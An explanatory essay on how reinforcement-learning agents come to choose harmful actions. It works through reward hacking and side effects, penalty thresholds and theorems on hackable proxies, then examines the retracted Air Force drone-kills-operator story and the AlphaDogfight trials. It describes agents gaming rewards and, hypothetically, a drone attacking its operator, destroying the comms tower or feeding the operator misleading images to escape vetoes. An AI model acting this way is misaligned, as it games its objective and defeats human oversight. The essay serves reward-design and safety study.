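# Simulated reinforcement-learning agents that choose harmful actions as the shortest route to a goal: the documented cases and what they show

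## What it means for a trained agent to choose a harmful action

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts, a formula scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers do much of this training in simulators, where a crash does no real damage and it is easy to try again. In several reported cases, the trained programs crashed vehicles, blocked roads, attacked other players or colluded on prices because those actions scored best under the formula, or seemed to. A small example can introduce the terms needed to judge such reports.

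### A robot, a parcel and a vase

When a simulated robot has to carry a parcel across a room, the program that picks its moves is the *agent*, and everything the agent acts on is the *environment*. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count even a robot's own motors and the calculation of its score as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change either at will.

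At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, and picks an action. The environment then produces a new state and a number, the *reward*. The *reward function* is the formula that determines the reward. This robot loses 1 point for every step and gains 20 points at the goal. An *episode* is one run of the task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to every possible action in every state, and training shifts those probabilities towards actions that have led to higher returns.

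A vase stands on the direct line to the goal. The route around it takes 10 steps and returns 20 − 10 = 10 points, while the route through it takes 6 steps and returns 14. Since the reward formula has no term for the vase, training favours the policy that breaks it.

The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase. If the penalty is 3 points, the short route still returns 11, which is more than the detour's 10. At 4 points the two routes tie, and at 5 the short route returns only 9. So the robot takes the detour only if the penalty is more than 4 points, which is what the shortcut saves.

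Many reward schemes use *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones by multiplying each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the detour is worth about 1.2 points and the shortcut about 7.1, mostly because the 20 points at the end of the detour arrive four steps later and are discounted more. The gap grows from 4 points to 5.9. The penalty for breaking the vase is discounted too, so if the vase breaks on the third step, the designer has to set the penalty at about 7.3 points to make the robot take the detour. A designer who chose a 5-point penalty based on undiscounted rewards, and then trained with discounting, would get a robot that breaks the vase.

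### What the reward leaves out

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an agenda for research on accidents in machine learning. In it, an agent earns reward only for moving a box across a room, so it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. Amodei and colleagues explain that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent pursuing it will do major damage for a tiny gain. The delivery robot, for example, would still break the vase if the detour were only one step longer than the shortcut, because the return would be 13 for the detour and 14 for the shortcut.

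A *side effect* here is a change to the world that the task did not require and that the reward has no term for. The *intended objective* is what the designer wanted, which was the parcel delivered and the vase left whole. The *proxy reward* is the formula used in training, which rewards speed and arrival. *Reward misspecification* is the mismatch between the two.

To measure the mismatch, experimenters often define the intended objective as a second score, the "true reward", and keep it hidden from the agent. Suppose the true reward for the delivery task equals the proxy minus 50 points for a broken vase. The detour then scores 10 on both, while the shortcut scores 14 on the proxy and −36 on the true reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is "unhackable" relative to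 a true reward if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The robot's proxy does not meet this definition, because switching from the detour to the shortcut raises the proxy return by 4 and lowers the true return by 46.

*Specification gaming*, which many researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well on the proxy reward while failing the intended objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face and earned the reward without any stacking. The most often retold example is a racing boat that circled for points and never finished its course.

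The Lego agent did not do its job, whereas the vase robot delivers its parcel but breaks a vase on the way. This difference is the usual reason for distinguishing specification gaming from side effects, and Amodei and colleagues treat them as two separate ways of writing a wrong objective. The categories overlap, because anyone who counts an intact vase as part of the intended objective can describe the broken one as specification gaming too. Published reports also use the terms loosely.

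In both situations the learning algorithm has worked properly. Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the specification of the task, and add that when the task is slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from across machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, such as a simulator bug that lets an agent skip the challenge. Fixing the first generally requires a new reward formula, and fixing the second generally requires a repair to the simulator. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together.

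Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard advice that a reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them even when doing so loses the game. The advice is sound for chess, where only winning matters and the rules already forbid anything unacceptable. In a room with a vase, much of what the designer cares about is how the agent gets the parcel across. A better reward would protect the vase only if the designer noticed the vase in advance and made its survival part of what the agent is asked to achieve.

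### Penalties and constraints

The designer can write the vase into the task in two ways, with different effects. One is a *penalty*, a negative reward attached to an unwanted event. An agent will still cause the event whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. Suppose a 5-point penalty makes the robot go around the vase, and then somebody moves the furniture so that the detour takes 14 steps. The detour now returns 6 and the shortcut, after the penalty, returns 9, so the robot breaks the vase again, although nobody has changed the reward function. Bista (2026) makes the same point in the open textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, using drones that serve as flying mobile-phone masts. Their reward adds up quality of service and subtracts weighted penalties for energy, collisions and rule violations. If the weights on safety are too low, the trained policy may break the safety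 rules.

A *constraint* limits how often an unwanted event may occur, however much reward it would bring. Under a limit of zero broken vases, the robot takes the detour whether the detour is 10 steps long or 14. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the prevalent form as maximising the expected total reward subject to specific safety constraints. If the limit is above zero, the best policy will tend to use up whatever it allows. If the robot is allowed to break one vase in a hundred episodes, it does best by taking the shortcut exactly that often, which raises its average return from 10 to 10.04.

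The two devices reflect a disagreement about what a goal is. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" says that maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal captures all that people mean by goals and purposes. On that view, a single well-chosen formula should be enough. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) argues from practice that real problems are usually easiest to state with several objectives, one to maximise and the others to restrict what policies can do. For the vase robot, a huge penalty would have much the same effect as a ban. The difference matters in practice when the designer does not know how much the shortcut might one day be worth.

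Neither device prevents harm that the designer didn't think of. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent in the same room could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that listing every such harm may not be feasible. They suggest that the designer meant something closer to doing the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", which no simulator can compute as it stands.

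### What "choose" and "harm" mean here

The robot chose to break the vase in the sense that training selected that action. The policy assigns it a high probability because similar moves were followed by higher returns in earlier episodes. The agent need not have weighed the vase against finishing sooner, or had any notion of breakage. The state may list the vase's coordinates or omit the vase altogether, but either way it does not include what the vase is worth to its owner. Dharna and colleagues likewise observe that game-playing agents that ran up high scores while neglecting the object of the game did not know that the behaviour was undesirable.

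Harm here means harm inside the simulator. A variable changes from "whole" to "broken", a simulated car and a simulated pedestrian occupy the same position, or another player's score drops, but nobody is hurt. How these events came about matters because the same kind of reward formula could train a machine that moves among real people. Whether the result would carry over has to be judged case by case.

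### What a well-documented case must show

Four things have to be in place before a report can support the claim that an agent chose harm because harm paid.

1. A learned policy. A hand-written script that breaks vases shows only that vases can break. The behaviour has to come out of training.
2. A known reward function. Without the formula nobody can tell whether the harmful action earned anything.
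3. A harm that the simulator represents. If the vase is a picture on the floor with no "broken" state, the damage exists only in the eye of the person watching the video.
4. A comparison showing that the harmful action paid better than the safe one under that same reward function.

The comparison between the returns of the harmful action and its alternative is the easiest part for reports to omit, but it matters a great deal. Suppose a robot loses 10 points for breaking a vase, so that the shortcut through the vase returns 4 and the detour returns 10. The reward function favors the detour, but early in training the robot may still drive through the vase because it has not yet found the way round. This is *under-training*, in which the agent has not reached the policy that its reward function rates highest. On video, this robot looks the same as one whose reward function has no penalty for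 breaking the vase, but more training should correct the first robot's behavior and would only reinforce the second's. Another possible cause is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal that matched the right one throughout training. A robot trained only in rooms where the shortest path was clear may have learned to go straight when its designer wanted it to deliver without damage, and its reward function could still be faultless.

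The preprint *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a case that comes close to meeting all four requirements, with dirt under a rug in place of a broken vase. A cleaning robot works on a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of squares that do not look dirty to a cheap sensor, so a covered patch counts as clean. The true reward is the number of deliveries to the bin.

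Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt made no deliveries and ended with a sensor reading of 24.0, the maximum. The policy that used the bin made an average of 3.6 deliveries and ended with a reading of 23.9. Osei then trained an agent for 500 episodes on the sensor's score, plus a small bonus for moving towards its next target. The trained agent covered two patches, delivered nothing and reached a reading of 23.

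The policy is learned, the formula is public, and the simulator records the hidden dirt, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Covering the dirt and delivering it give the same final reading, so the proxy gave the agent no reason to deliver, but this doesn't show that the agent preferred concealment. Covering is quicker and should therefore give a higher return under the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, but the comparison reports final readings, not discounted returns. The counts are also inconsistent, since a reading of 23 implies three cleared squares and a later tally lists two for the same run. The trained agent also worked on only one fixed layout.

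### The kinds of evidence

The vase robot meets only three of the four requirements because nobody trained it. It is a theoretical example. Theory can show which policy scores highest under a reward function and what penalty would change that, but not whether a learning algorithm would find the policy. Until someone produces the training run, retold stories, such as the one about a military drone that killed its operator, can show only that experts find a failure plausible.

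Accidents in research are better evidence because they show that the failure occurs when nobody is looking for it. Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues assembled, 16 are new firsthand accounts by the scientists involved. The others come from interviews and publications, sometimes with details that the researchers added later. These accounts are good testimony about what happened, but they often lack a measured alternative to the agent's action.

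Controlled experiments can show cause because the experimenter creates the gap between the proxy and the true reward, and can vary one factor while holding the others fixed. Their limitation is that the experimenter also put the shortcut there. Audits of reward functions, such as those critics have done for simulated cars, can show that a published reward function scores a dangerous policy higher than a safe one, whether or not any trained car drove that way. Simulated societies and markets can show whether agents that pursue their own scores end up harming one another, which experiments with a single agent cannot test.

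Trials of language-model agents can show how a trained system behaves when given a goal in words, but the rewards used to train it are seldom public, so these trials usually don't meet the second requirement. Experimenters can test the diagnosis by adding the missing constraint and keeping everything else the same. If the harm stops, the harmful action was advantageous because the constraint was missing.

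## When theory says that harm pays best

The comparison that decided whether the robot broke the vase works for any two policies. Call the harmful policy's expected return G_h, leaving out any penalty for the harm, and call the number of harms it causes in an average episode N_h. The safe policy has G_s and N_s. If each harm costs the agent p points, the two policies are worth G_h − p × N_h and G_s − p × N_s. When the harmful policy causes more harms than the safe one, it is also worth more as long as

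p < (G_h − G_s) / (N_h − N_s).

The top of the fraction is what the agent gains by doing harm, and the bottom is the number of extra harms it causes to get that gain. For the vase robot, it is 4 points divided by one vase.

### What moves the threshold

Suppose a simulated van earns 50 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per step. The road through a market square takes 20 steps, and in one run out of ten the van hits a pedestrian and drives on. The ring road takes 30 steps and nobody gets hurt. Before any penalty, the van scores 30 through the square and 20 on the ring road, so the ring road scores higher on average only if the penalty per collision exceeds a threshold of 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 points. A 50-point penalty would cancel the whole delivery reward, but the van would still average 25 points through the square. Rarer harms need larger penalties, so if the van hit someone in one run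 out of a hundred, the threshold would be 1,000 points.

The step cost changes the top of the fraction. Both routes end in the same delivery, so the square is better only because it saves ten steps. If the designer doubles the step cost to make the van hurry, the threshold doubles to 200, and a collision penalty of 150 is no longer enough to keep the van on the ring road. If the step cost is zero, the threshold is also zero and any penalty is enough.

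Discounting restores the incentive to take the short route even when steps carry no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 50 points are worth 41.3 at the end of the short route and 37.4 at the end of the long one. The formula still holds if harms are discounted like the rewards. The threshold is then about 43 points for a collision on the tenth step and about 48 for one on the twentieth, because later penalties are discounted more.

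Many simulators end the episode after a crash, and whether this deters the agent depends on the reward it would still have earned. If each step subtracts 1 point and there is no discounting, a collision that ends the run on the tenth step deprives the van of the 40 points it had left to gain, so the threshold falls from 100 to 60. But if the van is in a traffic jam, 100 steps from the shop, finishing the delivery returns −50, while crashing on the first step returns −1 before any crash penalty. The best policy is then to crash at once, unless the penalty is more than 49 points. A simulated wolf that ran into a rock, described two sections below, faced a similar choice.

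### A robot with two exits

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes a small grid world in which a robot's best option can be a bad ending. The grid is four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. The robot starts at the bottom left. The top right square is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square directly below it is an exit with a reward of −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the robot bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. Every other square has the same reward, usually −0.04, which acts as a penalty for each step.

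Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, describes how the best policy changes with that number when there is no discounting:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round in most places where the short way passes −1 |
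| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if that means bumping into walls many times |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

Intermediate policies fill the gaps between the ranges. The last row is also a failure, because a robot that earns points for every step has no incentive to finish.

The switch at the harsh end is easiest to follow in the square just left of the −1 exit. The robot can walk straight into the bad exit, or go up one square and then right into the good one. If moves never slipped, the good exit would take one more step and give 2 points more, so the bad exit would be better only at step penalties above 2. Slipping lowers that threshold. A robot that aims for the good exit needs 2.33 steps on average and still lands in the bad one 12% of the time. A robot that aims for the bad exit needs 1.38 steps on average and ends up in the good one 9% of the time. The average exit rewards are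 therefore 0.75 and −0.82, so aiming for the good exit gains 1.57 points but takes 0.95 more steps. The two options tie at a penalty of about 1.65 points per step, slightly above the figure in Gao's notes.

aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, a notebook of code that accompanies the textbook, solves the grid at −4 per step, and the robot in this square walks into the −1 exit. Doing so is worth about −6.3, against −8.6 for heading to the good exit. At the usual step cost of 0.04 the order is reversed. Hahsler, in *MDP*, calculates 0.70 for going up and −0.65 for walking into the bad exit. Gao's map sends the robot up from this square even in the harshest range, but University of Waterloo's *Lecture 14 Markov Decision Process* agrees with the textbook's code, and so does the arithmetic.

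The −1 exit already carries a penalty, but the robot takes it because staying would lose more points. If each step loses 4 points, the designer would have to lower the bad exit's value to about −3.85 before the robot in that square turned towards the good one.

The same grid shows the effect of discounting. From one square further down, the robot can reach the good exit in three moves by passing the bad one, or in seven by going round. Without discounting, and with a penalty of 0.04 per step, Hahsler finds the long way slightly better, at 0.651 against 0.633. With a discount factor of 0.9, aimacode gets a policy that goes up past the bad exit, although the commentary beside the output still describes the long way round.

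### What happens to things the reward leaves out

The designer of the grid world gave the bad exit a penalty. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead studies rewards that omit something the designer cares about, and proves when the omission must lead to a bad outcome.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the designer is better off when any of them rises. Raising any attribute uses up part of a shared budget, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot gets a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world, staying within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

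The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, and so raise the proxy, which means the process would not have settled yet. The proxy doesn't have to penalize the omitted attribute for this to happen, because lowering the attribute frees resources the robot can spend elsewhere.

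Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If, for example, no value can fall below zero, and revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, total utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, with all four values at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, lower than at the start, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero.

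An omitted attribute at its floor is not always a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their first theorem unsurprising. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which utility must eventually fall below any given level. The states that are both feasible and at least that good must form a *compact* set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also have a sufficiently low floor. The set is compact, for example, if utility and resource use are each sums over the attributes, the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never shrink towards zero, and the utility gained per unit of resources falls as the attribute grows.

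Simple cases often fail these conditions. Suppose two attributes can sum to at most 10, and utility is that sum. A robot that counts only the first attribute drives the second as low as possible, but each point lost from the second is gained in the first, so utility stays at 10. The sum has no diminishing returns, so the compactness condition fails. In a room with a vase, the loss is limited because the vase can break only once, however far the robot optimises. If the vase stands in a corner, away from every useful route, keeping it whole uses no resources, so the robot has no reason to touch it. The theorem applies best to quantities that can keep falling, such as a community's trust, and that continue to compete with the proxy as they fall.

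Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a robot can safely raise a suitably chosen proxy if it holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, because any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. They admit that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Their other remedy is for a human to regularly replace the proxy with one based on whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the human to react and does not waste resources.

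### When a proxy cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine when a designer's proxy can be incomplete but still unhackable. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. In symbols, J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′) for some policies π and π′ in the set, where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. A tie under either function does not count.

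The van example shows how strict this is. Suppose the penalty is 150 points per collision, above the threshold of 100, while the hidden true reward subtracts 1,000 points per collision. Suppose also that there is a third policy, in which the van stays at the depot until the 60-step time limit.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 20 | 20 |
| Market square | 15 | −70 |
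| Stay at the depot | −60 | −60 |

The ring road ranks first on both proxy and true return, so the penalty works for a van that finds the best policy. The pair of reward functions is still hackable, because a van that switches from waiting at the depot to driving through the square raises its proxy return by 75 and lowers its true return by 10. The designer would have to set the penalty above 900 for both returns to rank the policies in the same order.

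A proxy reward can leave out a task without causing harm. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable, meaning it never reverses the owner's ranking of two outcomes. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two.

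The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot may choose its actions at random. One policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, so it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 for the owner. Another policy always cleans only the attic and scores 1 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse for the owner. Trained policies commonly randomize their actions in this way.

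Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains all random policies, a pair of reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them rates every policy the same or the two rank all policies identically. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If the available policies fill a solid region in the space of those frequencies, two reward functions whose weights point in even slightly different directions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not prevent this, because those policies still fill a solid region, though a smaller one.

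With a finite list of policies there are gaps between the points, and a proxy can differ from the true reward without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues originally claimed that a useful unhackable proxy always exists in this case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy can only match that order, reverse it or rank the two equally, so no proxy is both informative and different from the true ranking.

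### Recent extensions

Some recent work uses a weaker requirement than a perfect ranking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. In the van example, taking the ring road maximises the proxy and also has the highest true return of the three policies, so the proxy is not hackable relative to any of them. This definition is closer to what a designer usually wants to know, but it considers only the policy that maximises the proxy, so it would not detect a van that got stuck on the market square.

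*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a proxy can cause severe misalignment by adding even a small reward for a step on the way to the goal. Designers often add such rewards to guide learning. In the paper's main example, reaching the goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct everywhere except at the intermediate step, where it gives M/20. An agent that stays at that step keeps collecting M/20, while one that goes on to the goal averages much less over the long wait. The agent that maximises its average proxy reward therefore never goes on to the goal.

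*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers errors in the simulator rather than the reward. It calls a pair of world models exploitable if one policy beats another in the first model but loses to it in the second. Suppose the van's simulator makes every pedestrian jump aside in time. N_h is then zero inside the simulator, so the market square is the better route there however large the penalty. The preprint proves that on large sets of policies some such reversal is essentially unavoidable unless the two models rank all policies in the same order or one model rates them all equally. Even for a finite set of policies, there is no general guarantee of a safe approximation to a world model. The preprint also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before errors in its model might reverse a ranking by more than a chosen margin.

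### Optimal policies and trained ones

None of these results involves a training run. The notebook that solved the grid world calculated the best policy directly from the full map and the exact probabilities of slipping. A learning agent has no such map, and too little training can leave it far from the best policy. A van that has never left the depot could find the market square before the ring road, since the square is closer to the goal, and settle on that route even with a penalty of 150. Conversely, a van with a penalty of 50 may never discover the square, and its clean record would not be evidence of a good reward function.

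Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot pushes the proxy to its maximum. In the content example, a system that stopped halfway would have left its designer better off. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about how far training gets, but their definition counts every reversed pair of policies, including pairs that would never come up in training. They concede that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, although such a policy would technically make its reward function hackable. They write that hacking cannot occur with an unhackable pair of reward functions, but is far from guaranteed with a hackable one.

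The gap between trained and optimal policies can also close suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulated running robot. Better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that earlier agents had not found in years of training on the task. It scored so far above all previous results that it broke the simulator.

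## The drone that was said to kill its operator

In June 2023 news outlets reported that a US Air Force drone, trained in a simulator to destroy missile sites, had killed its human operator because the operator kept calling off strikes. The Air Force denied the story, and the officer who had told it took it back. There is therefore no training run to examine, but the story includes a rough description of a reward scheme, and we can work out what such a scheme would favour.

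### From a talk in London to a correction

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a summit on the future of air combat at its London headquarters. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. He was working on flight tests of F-16s that can dogfight under computer control. Robinson and Bridgewater's write-up for the Society, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, covers his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

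Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites. When the operator refused a strike, Hamilton said, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from its objective. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton told all this in the first person, saying "We were training it in simulation".

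The Guardian (2023) reported on 1 June that, according to an official, an Air Force drone had "decided to 'kill' its operator" in a virtual test staged by the US military. The Defense Post's *US AI-Enabled Drone Attacked Its Operator in Simulated Test* also reported the event as an official's disclosure, and both articles relied on Hamilton's account.

The Air Force denied the story that Thursday evening, and the Society published Hamilton's retraction the next day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said that the department had run no such simulation and that Hamilton had meant his comments to be "anecdotal". According to the Society's notice, Hamilton "mis-spoke", and the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the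 Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI, real or simulated, in this way.

Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) concluded that there was no evidence for the incident, though the fact-checkers could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run or find out who had devised the thought experiment. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* pointed out that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton led a group. The denial alone would have left some doubt, but Hamilton, the only source for the story, withdrew it.

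The uncorrected version kept spreading. An Instagram video posted on the day of the Society's notice presented the attack as fact. Tuquero (2023) rated the claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*.

### A reward that would make the killing pay

Hamilton gave no formula, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes strikes on three of them. A drone that obeys earns 70 points. If killing the operator first lets it destroy all ten sites, it earns 100. A penalty of more than 30 points for killing the operator should therefore be enough to prevent it. A penalty of 50, for example, would reduce the drone's total to 50. But destroying the radio tower also stops the vetoes and carries no penalty, so the drone can still earn 100 points that way.

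| Reward | Obey | Kill the operator first | Destroy the tower first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points per approved strike, nothing for others | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Even against a direct attack on the operator, the 50-point penalty is enough only if vetoes are rare. If the operator vetoes six sites, the drone earns 40 points by obeying and 50, after the penalty, by killing the operator. A more cautious operator vetoes more sites, so the drone gains more from the killing. The designer could also penalize destroying the tower, but the drone might still fly out of radio range.

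The reward scheme in the last row of the table deals with all these tricks, because an unapproved strike earns nothing. But once the drone has made its seven approved strikes, it loses nothing by killing the operator, so the designer still needs a penalty for killing the operator, though a small one will do. The drone also now gains 10 points for every veto it can turn into an approval. If it controls the pictures that the operator sees, it may score highest by sending misleading ones.

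The effect of killing the operator also depends on whether the drone can fire without an order. If it can fire despite a veto and loses no points for doing so, it can ignore the operator and still earn 100. If it can fire only after a "yes", killing the operator ends its strikes. Killing the operator raises its score only if a veto blocks the shot, or takes away too many points, while silence leaves the drone free to fire. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the final "go/no go", and Hamilton described an operator who "would say yes" to a strike. These descriptions suggest that the drone needed permission, in which case the story does not make sense. The War Zone raised much the same problem when it asked whether a system that needed human input before a lethal strike had somehow been allowed to rewrite its own parameters.

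### What a real run would have needed

A simulator can represent an operator as only a stream of yes and no signals from a script. For the drone to kill the operator or destroy the tower, the simulator would have to give the target a location, allow a missile to destroy it, and stop the vetoes when that happens. The drone would also have to be able to aim at its own side. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for such an attack when they could have ruled it out, for example with geofencing, which is software that bars a machine from certain areas. Finally, the episode would have to continue after the operator's death, or the drone would have no time to collect the extra points.

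The learning algorithm would then have to come across the attack. If an untrained drone picks its first target at random from twelve objects (ten sites, the operator and the tower), it hits the operator in about one run out of twelve. If it can aim at any of 10,000 squares on a map, it does so in one run out of 10,000, and training of ordinary length might include too few hits to learn from. With only seven missiles, attacking the operator would also lower the drone's score. A drone that obeys still scores 70, but one that uses a missile on the operator has six left and scores 60.

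For the second half of the story to happen, the drone would have needed more training under the new penalty, with enough random variation left in its behaviour for it to hit the tower. All of this is possible. The section after next describes a small version that researchers have built, a grid world in which an agent can disable its own off-switch.

### What the hypothetical can show

Hamilton defended the example after withdrawing it. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to in order to realise that this is a plausible ...". This is reasonable as a point about reward design. A designer who drew up the table above would see, without running a simulator or training an agent, that the first two rewards were faulty.

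But the table, like the calculations about the vase robot, can't replace a training run, and it can't show that any real drone has such a reward. The switch from the operator to the tower is hypothetical, so it is only a second calculation, although it sounds like something a trainer observed. If a trainer had observed it, it would have been the most informative part of the story, because it would show a learning agent getting around a new penalty.

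That is why it mattered that Hamilton first described the story as a test. The defence and AI experts a BBC reporter spoke to were all very sceptical of his claims. One said the original story seemed to lack "important context", according to TigPost's copy of the report.

### A simulated dogfight that did take place

Three years earlier, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run a large public trial for which it invited eight teams to train learning agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and the practice opponents. In the final on 20 August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five fights.

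According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agent won by turning towards its opponent at once, flying straight at it while firing its gun, and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots in training contests are normally forbidden to come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The rule prevents accidents and also reflects a danger of real combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris.

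DARPA's own announcement, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), credits "aggressive and precise maneuvers" and does not mention head-on attacks or training rules. But other reports support the Center's description. Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes a tactic of manoeuvring hard from the start to take high-angle gunshots. Warrior Maven reports that the agents in these simulated fights had not yet learned to follow combat training rules.

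Against other agents, Heron's pilot scored 213 kills and died 16 times, or about 13 kills for every death. This is an excellent record in a simulator, where dying only loses the round, but for a human pilot it would mean a 7% chance of dying in each fight. The agent probably made close passes because they helped it win and its training didn't penalize them enough to deter it. Neither DARPA's announcement nor the Center's report gives the reward that Heron used, which might have included a penalty for flying too close that was too small.

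The simulator may also have made the tactic more effective than it would be in real flight. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the event, told Aviation Today (2020) that Heron's agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat. A head-on pass is more likely to succeed when the agent always knows exactly where its opponent is.

Early in the contest, agents also repeatedly flew into the ground, but for a different reason. Crashing loses the fight, so the cause was too little training. The agents improved with practice, although one of the four finalists still crashed three times on the last day. Heron, by contrast, was still attacking head-on after a year of training, and was winning fights that way.

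The simulator gave a true score only at the end of a fight, which makes learning slow. Extra rewards along the way, known as *reward shaping*, can help, but DeMay and colleagues also warn that shaping tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". They trained their own agents on tasks that started easy and gradually became harder, and in fights against earlier versions of the same agent, which can make shaping unnecessary. These methods would not have ruled out the head-on attack, though, because rewarding an agent only for winning also rewards that attack when it wins.

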